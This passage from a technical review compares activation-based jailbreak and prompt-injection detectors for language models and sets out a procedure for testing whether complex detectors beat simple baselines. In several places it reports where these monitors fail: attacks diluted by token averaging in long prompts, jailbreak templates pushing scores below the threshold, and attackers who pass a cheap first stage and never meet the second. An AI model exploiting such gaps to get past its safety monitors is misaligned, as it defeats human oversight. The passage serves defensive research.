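| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |

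The better of the two new methods clearly beats Mahalanobis distance on GPT-oss, by 0.076. The gain is between 0.02 and 0.04 on Ministral, Llama and the small Qwen2 model, and only 0.003 on Qwen3 and Gemma. These figures favor the new methods because each figure uses whichever method did better on that model. An operator who had settled on FreqMask-KM would have lost 0.045 on Gemma.

On GPT-oss, the Gaussian mixture, which doesn't use an SAE, does better than either new method. Averaged over the five larger models, it scores 0.903, compared with 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.904 for FreqMask-KM and 0.909 for LearnedMask-LoRA. Much of the gain over Mahalanobis distance may therefore come from describing the safe data as several groups, which the much older Gaussian mixture also does.

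The baseline might also have done better with more tuning. Chen and colleagues tried five regularization strengths for Mahalanobis distance, and the weakest performed best on all six models, so even weaker regularization might have worked better. They chose the settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to calculate, so none of these methods entirely avoids using them.

AUROC understates the gain. On Qwen3, LearnedMask-LoRA leads Mahalanobis distance by only 0.003 in AUROC, but it catches 58.1% of unsafe examples at an FPR of 5%, compared with 45.8%. On Ministral, the rates are 68.5% and 45.8%. On Gemma, the gain disappears on both measures, with rates of 64.2% and 64.1%. The Gaussian mixture again accounts for much of the difference, catching 63.9% on Qwen3 and 66.4% on Ministral. The supervised probe catches more than 90% on all five larger models.

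Chen and colleagues also tested FreqMask-KM without feature selection. Its AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.781 on GPT-oss and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma. On the other four models, it changed by at most 0.014, with no change on Llama, so feature selection can't explain the method's lead over Mahalanobis distance on those four models. Choosing the most frequent features separately for each group, which seems closer to the idea of local sparsity, lowered the average from 0.904 to 0.790. LearnedMask-LoRA also uses separate features for each group but scores well, so how the features are chosen evidently matters.

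Unfamiliar harmless data caused a much larger drop. When Chen and colleagues added two new harmless datasets to the test, FreqMask-KM's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. With thresholds set to flag 5% of familiar harmless examples, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model.

Half of the unsafe examples fell into two to nine groups, half of the new benign examples fell into one to three, and the two sets of groups never overlapped. The researchers repaired the scores by rescaling them separately in each group, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new benign data as labeled examples. This raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model. After the same rescaling, LearnedMask-LoRA beat the supervised probe on all six models by 0.006 to 0.023.

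One percent of the unsafe data is about 3,100 examples. These come from the same sources as the test, so the repaired detectors have already been exposed to the kinds of attack in it. The rescaling may also mainly reflect which groups the two new collections belong to. A third unfamiliar collection could fall into other groups and cause the same false alarms as before.

### Scoring prompts against known attacks

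Benign-only detectors have the same weakness when models accept images as well as text. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, first repeated the test used for JailDAM, a detector that learns to reconstruct benign inputs and flags those it reconstructs badly. JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.955, while plain Mahalanobis distance, fitted on 414 benign examples using a middle layer of the vision-language model LLaVA, reached 0.994. A score that high leaves almost no room for a better detector to show an advantage.

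Hua and colleagues then made the test harder by adding unfamiliar benign data, such as questions about medical images. JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.913 in their original setup to 0.706, and the share of its flags that were correct fell from 95% to 57%.

Their solution is to measure how close a prompt is to known attacks as well as to benign prompts. A small neural network first compresses the activation at the last token to 256 numbers. It learns to keep prompts from the same dataset together, different datasets apart, and the benign and malicious centers far from each other. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) then fits a mean and covariance to each dataset and computes

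score(x) = distance to the nearest benign dataset − distance to the nearest malicious dataset

Suppose a medical question has a Mahalanobis distance of 15 from the nearest benign dataset and 22 from the nearest malicious one. A benign-only detector with a threshold of 10 would flag it, but its contrastive score is 15 − 22 = −7, well on the benign side. A jailbreak with a benign distance of 12 and a malicious distance of 9 scores +3. A second version, KCD, replaces the Mahalanobis distances with the distances to the 50th-nearest benign and malicious examples.

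The new test mixed text and images and included a type of attack that the training data didn't. The results on LLaVA, using layer 16 for the last two detectors, were:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second model fitted on attacks | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
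| MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

The first two rows show how much attack examples can help. Both versions of JailDAM use the same general-purpose embeddings, but the second compares how well two models reconstruct an input, one fitted on benign inputs and the other on attacks. That change alone accounts for 0.126 of the 0.197 gap between JailDAM and MCD.

MCD therefore ought to be compared with a linear probe trained on the same attacks and activations, and the main results contain no such probe. The logistic regression they do include scores 0.617, but it reads embeddings from a separate model. MCD is closer to a linear probe than it looks. If there were one benign and one malicious dataset with the same covariance Σ, the difference between the squared distances would be

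D²(benign) − D²(malicious) = 2(μ(malicious) − μ(benign))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

This is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in a linear probe. Any advantage over a probe on the compressed activations would have to come from using several datasets with different covariances. The compression may also help, since Hua and colleagues found that detection got worse without it. But training the compression to separate datasets also favors features that identify a prompt's source.

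MCD's false positive rate (FPR) of 15.2% is high for an AUROC of 0.986. Hua and colleagues set the threshold on data held out from training, and the test prompts came from a different mix. They argue that the high AUROC means the detector would still catch many attacks at an FPR below 1%, but the SAA attacks on MTK show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this.

Because MCD and KCD compare prompts with known attacks, they also missed an unfamiliar kind, jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, until the researchers added examples to the training data. Five to ten examples were enough for a large improvement. The two detectors need little extra computation, adding between 4% and 5.5% to the time LLaVA takes to read a prompt.

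### Following a prompt from token to token

Most of the detectors so far reduce a prompt to the activation at its last token. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examines what this leaves out. Doda trained probes on plain harmful and benign requests, then placed unseen harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. The probes caught about 95% of the plain harmful requests on all three models but only 64% to 87% of the disguised ones.

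Larger probes did not consistently improve jailbreak detection. The probes compress the activation to 64 numbers before classifying it, and Doda tried up to 1,024. The detection rate rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral, and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original harmful request inside the template. The same probe flagged all 279 when he applied it to the tokens of that request, but the score had fallen below the threshold by the last token. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless question in XSTest.

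Doda's alternative compares the whole sequence of activations with two hidden Markov models, one fitted on harmful prompts and one on benign prompts. Each assumes that a prompt moves between two unobserved states. It learns which activations are typical of each state and how likely the prompt is to switch states at the next token. After reducing the activations to 64 dimensions, Doda scores a prompt of T tokens as

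score = (1/T) × [ln p(sequence | harmful) − ln p(sequence | benign)]

He set the threshold on plain requests, without using jailbreaks or XSTest.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught, last token → sequence | XSTest flagged, last token → sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% → 98.1% | 23.0% → 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% → 97.0% | 32.5% → 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% → 97.0% | 36.0% → 6.0% |

The detection rate rose and false alarms fell, so a different threshold can't explain the result. Both detectors were trained on the same kind of plain prompts, and the baseline had left plenty of room for improvement.

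The sequence detector both reads more tokens and takes their order into account, so the comparison doesn't show how much the order matters. A linear probe that averages its scores over the same tokens would show this. It is also unclear whether the sequence detector responds to the harmful request or the jailbreak template. The XSTest questions have no templates around them, so a detector that gave high scores to anything in a template would get the same results. Testing it on harmless requests inside the templates would distinguish these explanations. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a detector ready for use.

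### Google's probes for long inputs

Averaging scores over tokens can hide an attack in a very long prompt. Suppose each attack token scores +5 and each harmless token scores −1. A prompt with 100 of each averages +2. A prompt with 100 attack tokens and 899,900 harmless ones averages −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 of a prompt with no attack.

Kramár and colleagues tested this by inserting requests for help with cyberattacks into very long prompts of computer code. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

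| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| Attention in short windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 2.38% |

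The weighted error combines the false-alarm and miss rates on nine test sets. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

The second probe is the simplest fix. It keeps a running average of token scores, giving the newest token half the weight, and takes the highest value. It found most of the hidden attacks, but each harmless token is another chance for a high score, and a long prompt contains hundreds of thousands of tokens. It also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

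An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. A weighted average can still dilute an attack if each harmless token keeps a little weight. The fourth probe therefore takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), where j runs over the ten tokens ending at t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its weight. A single odd token affects this score less than it would affect a plain maximum, and harmless text outside the window does not affect it.

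Differences between random seeds are too small to explain the windowed probe's gain over the linear probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. When they resampled the seeds and repeated the selection, the windowed probe beat both linear probes every time. Choosing the best seed instead of a typical one lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while changing from the averaging linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9.

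The most complex designs performed about equally well. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs automatically, produced a probe with a weighted error of 2.53%. The windowed probe beat it in 51% of the resamples.

The more complex windowed probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than the linear probe, 2.41% compared with 70.48%. The improvement was much smaller on short prompts, where the share of missed attacks fell from 13.69% to 8.58%, and on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, where it fell from 47.56% to 42.46%.

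More varied training data worked about as well as the new design. The ordinary attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks after training on short prompts, but only 1.34% after training on long ones. The windowed design mainly saved Google the cost of training on long prompts. That helps a company that has to retrain its probes, but it doesn't show that a simpler architecture can't do the task.

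### When complexity helped

The clearest gains came from detectors that used information the baseline had lost or never had. Doda's sequence detector used tokens that the last-token probe left out, and Google's windowed probe prevented averaging from hiding a short attack. MCD was trained on attacks that were not in JailDAM's training data, although a linear probe could have been trained on them too. In each case, the baseline also made many errors on the test.

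EleutherAI's baseline was close to chance on several tasks, which left room for improvement, but normalizing flows and SAE features built from the same activations did no better. The difference between normal and faulty behavior was small compared with the overall variation, and nothing in the benign data indicated where to look for it.

Even where complex detectors did better, a simpler change sometimes achieved nearly the same result. A Gaussian mixture on raw activations came within 0.006 of Chen and colleagues' better method on average, and training Google's simpler attention probe on long prompts made up most of its shortfall. The case for a complex detector is stronger when such changes aren't possible, for example because nobody has examples of the attacks or because training on long prompts costs too much.

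## How to test whether a complex detector adds value

Past comparisons were most informative when the baseline left room for improvement and both detectors had the same training data. Researchers can arrange both conditions in advance. The procedure below starts with the steps that take the least work, because an afternoon spent on a baseline may show that a planned test can't measure whether the complex detector adds value.

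### State the claim

A complex detector might catch more attacks than a simple one, transfer better to new sources, use less compute, need fewer labels or give clearer explanations. Each of these advantages needs its own comparison. Researchers who don't choose a comparison beforehand can end up reporting whichever one favors the complex detector.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, train a text encoder to place harmful and benign texts far apart, then compare two ways of using its output. One is logistic regression. The other clusters the examples of each class and checks whether a new text is closer to a harmful or a benign cluster center. The cluster method's AUROC was slightly higher than logistic regression's on one of four benchmarks and at most 0.017 lower on the others, which doesn't support a claim of better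 detection. When they applied each detector to benchmarks it hadn't been fitted on, the cluster method was more accurate by an average of 1.59 percentage points over 12 transfers, which supports a modest claim about transfer.

They also report that the cluster method uses 66% to 75% fewer labels than logistic regression. On one benchmark, both methods used about 12,000 labeled prompts to adapt the encoder and choose settings, and logistic regression used another 36,000. The cluster method evidently works without the extra 36,000, but this doesn't show that logistic regression needs them. A fair test would train both methods on the same 12,000 prompts and then add labels in steps.

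Claims about explanations need baselines too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found SAE features promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but then got similar results with simpler methods.

### Run baselines from the cheapest up

Each baseline answers a different question about the test.

| Baseline | What a high score suggests |
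|---|---|
| Word counts, length or position | A detector can pass the test without activations |
| Distance from benign prompts | Labeled attacks may be unnecessary |
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of activations is enough |
| General language model with an instruction | Nobody needs to train a detector, though each check costs more |

The text-only baseline can be simpler than word counts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports that a baseline using only the texts' lengths and their position in the conversation reaches an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation of injection probes, so a probe that scores 0.98 there may have learned nothing about injections.

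Guo and colleagues compared Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, with baselines that used word counts and length. Jev won on 25 of 31 benchmarks. The word-count baseline was trained on labels from each benchmark and Jev was not, so even a tie would have supported the claim that Jev needs fewer labels.

A prompted language model is harder to use fairly as a baseline, because its results depend on the instruction. Fomin tried four instructions on the same prompts. The share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11%, at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.4%, to 93%, at an FPR of 18.9%. A researcher who tried only one instruction could have made the baseline look useless or excellent. It is more useful to compare the detectors at the same FPR. At 3.5%, Fomin's probe caught 68.2% of these injections and the prompted model caught 46.0%.

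### Give every detector the same advantages

If only the complex detector gets new training data, a reader can't tell whether the data or the design produced the gain. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* isolates the effect of data by keeping the probe's design fixed. The researchers added injection-free conversations and harmless text formatted like an injection to the training data. Across six models, false alarm rates on injection-free conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27% in applications the probes had trained on. The same data also helped a text-only filter, so a fair comparison would have to train every baseline on it.

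The same applies to stored reference prompts and labeled attacks, so MCD needed a comparison with a linear probe trained on the same attacks.

Choosing the best layer can also create an apparent gain. Suppose 32 layers are equally good, and each layer's measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the 32 will look about 1 point better than it is. Errors in neighboring layers are usually correlated, so the real effect is probably smaller, but a baseline that uses one fixed layer doesn't benefit from it at all. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) chooses the layer with the highest cross-validation accuracy for its probe and warns that this is not fully nested selection, in which researchers choose the layer on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another part that had no influence on the choice.

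Researchers should also spend similar effort tuning each method. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each of theirs. Kramár and colleagues tried eight more instructions for their prompted baseline and found no significant improvement, so a poor choice of instruction is less likely to explain the results.

### Check whether the baseline leaves room

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares a linear probe with a more complex detector that processes a prompt in sequence. On harmful requests from AdvBench, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 and the complex detector's was 0.981. On HarmBench, the figures were 1.000 and 0.947. Because the probe's AUROC was already at the maximum on both benchmarks, these tests could not have shown that the complex detector was better.

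When the best baseline is at the ceiling, researchers should say that the test can't measure an improvement in detection, then build a harder test with unseen sources or hard negatives. Reporting scores to another decimal place doesn't help. A tie at the ceiling also doesn't show that the detector that uses less compute is good enough.

### Decide how large a gain would matter

Researchers should choose the smallest useful gain in detection before they see the results, because afterwards it is tempting to call any positive difference useful. The choice depends on how much harm a missed attack does and how much the detector costs to run. If the claim is that a detector costs less to run, researchers should instead set the largest loss in detection that the operator would accept.

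The choice also determines how many attacks the test needs. Let d be the gain in detection rate at the same FPR, and p the share of attacks that exactly one of the two detectors catches. For an 80% chance of finding the gain with a paired test at the 5% level, the number of attacks is approximately

n = (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²))² / d²

Suppose 3% of attacks are caught only by the complex detector and 1% only by the simple one. Then the difference d is 0.02, the sum p is 0.04, and the test needs about 780 attacks. If the shares are 1% and 0.5%, it needs about 4,700. These numbers assume independent attacks, so thirty variations on one template don't count as thirty separate attacks.

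### Compare on the same prompts

Both detectors should then score the same prompts to allow a paired significance test, using thresholds set on separate validation data. Training with several random seeds shows whether the gain depends on a lucky run.

Results for each attack family can differ sharply from the overall result. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge requests, had a weighted error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for their windowed probe. But the probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.74%. On attacks rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. An operator who expects mostly known jailbreaks might prefer the probe even if the two cost the same.

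Testing many families separately makes a false positive more likely. With twelve independent tests and no real difference in any family, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Researchers should name the families they care about in advance or use a stricter significance level for each test.

### Measure what the detector adds

A detector that loses to the baseline may still be worth running alongside it. Its incremental value is the improvement it brings to a system that already has the simple detector. To measure this, researchers can fit a logistic regression on both scores:

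p(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × simple + b × complex + k))

They fit a, b and k on some sources, then check on others whether the combination beats the simple detector alone.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* shows why testing on other sources matters. It compares a word-count detector with and without added markers for suspicious phrases, such as references to system prompts. The markers raised AUROC from 0.896 to 0.920 on new prompts from familiar sources, but lowered it from 0.923 to 0.778 on unseen injections mixed with hard negatives.

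The paper also combines a RoBERTa classifier with a score from hand-written rules. On unseen harmful requests, AUROC stayed at about 0.867, while the TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 43.6% to 45.6%. This is weak evidence of a gain, because the TPR varied across training splits, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points for the classifier alone and 2.6 for the combination. The 1% FPR limit also allowed only three false alarms on 384 benign prompts.

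A weaker detector can add more to an existing detector than a stronger one can. Suppose an operator has a linear probe, can accept an FPR of 1%, and is considering adding detector A or B. To run two detectors together, the operator sets each to an FPR of 0.5% and flags a prompt if either detector does, so together they flag at most 1% of benign prompts.

| Detector | Missed per 1,000 attacks, alone at 1% | Missed alone at 0.5% | Missed with the probe, each at 0.5% |
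|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90 | 100 | – |
| A | 65 | 75 | 60 |
| B | 190 | 200 | 25 |

A is the best choice if the operator can run only one detector, but B is the better addition to the probe. B alone misses more than twice as many attacks as the probe, but it catches 75 of the 100 that the probe misses at 0.5%, leaving 25 undetected. A catches only 40 of them, leaving 60.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

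p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation with the probe's misses is 0.66 for A and 0.04 for B. Correlation reduces the gain from adding a detector, but the new detector still helps as long as it catches anything the old one misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how strongly the failures of seven real safeguards correlate. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this alone makes failures coincide. For a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on a model without safeguards, and the two runs' successes had a correlation of 0.620 across requests. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that baseline. Each attack was optimized against one safeguard at a time, so the correlations show whether safeguards failed on the same requests, not on identical prompts. They still suggest comparing detectors on attacks of similar difficulty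 before attributing a low or high correlation to their designs.

Another useful control is to combine two simple detectors. Averaging two imperfect scores often cancels some random error, so a complex detector has to add more than a second simple one would. Kantamneni and colleagues could not find combinations with SAE probes that consistently beat combinations of baselines alone. In a test they call a "quiver of arrows", they also chose the best method for each task on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the two choices on test data. With ample, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance.

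*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's defenses against requests for help with biological and other weapons, reports a more positive result. A linear probe and a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 let through fewer attacks together than either did alone. Adding a smaller separate classifier to the Haiku one helped only modestly. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's were, but the probe also performed better by itself, so correlation may not explain the whole difference. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test set, which favors combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

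### Count the cost

A detector can add value by using less compute. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues studied how well detectors work when they reuse representations that the guarded model already computes. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons, and tested them on attacks that included about 2,500 from people trying to break an earlier defense. For comparison, they also trained separate classifiers that used between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model.

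| Detector | Cost relative to the guarded model | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the one costing 0.6% |
| Probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than the one costing 25% |

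The moving-average probe and the probe with an added question perform similarly, although one uses thirty times as much compute as the other. Retraining more layers didn't clearly improve performance either. Some of the compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret. The separate classifiers might have done better with more training. No attacker in the study targeted the new detectors.

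A more complex probe can be practical when it needs so little extra compute. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports a score of 86.86 for a linear probe with 5,377 parameters and 88.20 for a small neural network with about 1.4 million. The network has 257 times as many parameters but is still far smaller than a language model with billions. If the gain held up on new sources, an operator would have little reason to reject the network because of the compute it uses.

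### Two-stage detection

A two-stage system runs a cheap detector on every prompt and a more expensive one only on those that look suspicious. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic passed on, the average cost is

C = C₁ + f × C₂

Suppose the guarded model uses 100 units of compute per prompt, a probe uses 0.1 and a separate classifier uses 25. If the probe passes 5% of prompts to the classifier, the average is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35 units per prompt, about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. If the first stage used 2 units instead of 0.1, the average would be 3.25.

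The formula closely reproduces the compute saving reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In an earlier two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43 times the second stage's compute. The newer system uses a probe that needs almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for an average of about 0.055. This is a reduction by a factor of 7.9, close to the reported factor of roughly eight. These systems check the model's answers as well as the prompts.

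| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence of lower cost is strong, but the evidence of greater robustness is much weaker because it rests on a handful of breaches. If both two-stage systems were equally hard to break and testers found six breaches in total, the probe-first system would have one or none about half the time. The probe-first system also refused more traffic than the other system.

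With fixed thresholds, a system that flags a prompt only when both stages do can't catch more attacks than either stage alone. But it raises fewer false alarms, so the operator can lower the second threshold and catch more attacks within the same false-positive rate limit. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that some two-stage systems slightly outperformed their strongest classifier, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors.

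Google's version uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining inputs to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap for most of the settings they compared, so the saving is clearer than the improvement in detection.

An attacker who gets past the first stage never faces the second, so researchers also need to attack the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed used estimates based on separate safeguards to predict that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but they refused 83%. One of their probes had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts but blocked none of the attacks optimized against it.

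### Studying a method before it wins

Some researchers may object that a new method deserves study before it can beat well-tuned baselines, and the results for probes support this. In the 2025 study, the probe that averaged over tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier, but scoring with a moving average made it competitive with larger classifiers. In 2026, a probe that read every layer and used a new training method came close to the Haiku classifier. The models and tests differed, so these results don't measure steady progress, but anyone who gave up on probes after the first result would have missed a useful detector.

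The results for SAE probes are less encouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues had reason to expect these probes to do better under difficult conditions, but found no consistent gain there either. They don't rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks, but further work on these probes needs a new reason to expect a gain.

The objection justifies research on a method that loses to the baseline, especially if the researchers can say where the method should eventually win and what result would change their minds, but it doesn't justify leaving out the baseline or telling an operator to deploy the method. The table below lists the conclusions that different results would support.

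| Pattern of results | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| A text-only baseline scores about as well as the probe | The test gives little evidence about the value of activations |
| The best baseline is at the ceiling and the complex detector ties with it | The test can't show whether the complex detector is better; build a harder one |
| The complex detector wins by a useful margin on unseen sources, over several seeds | It detects attacks of the tested kinds better |
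| The gain appears only on familiar sources | The detector may have learned to recognize sources |
| The gain disappears when the baseline gets the same data | The data accounts for the gain |
| The baseline has room to improve, and the confidence interval rules out a useful gain | The complex detector adds no useful detection on this test |
| The confidence interval includes both zero and a useful gain | The result is inconclusive; test more prompts |
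| The complex detector wins overall but loses on one attack family | The choice depends on which attacks the operator expects |
| The complex detector loses alone, but adding it helps more than adding a second simple detector | Run it alongside the baseline if the gain is worth the cost |
| Any loss in detection is within the agreed limit, and the cost is lower | Choose it to save money, without claiming better detection |
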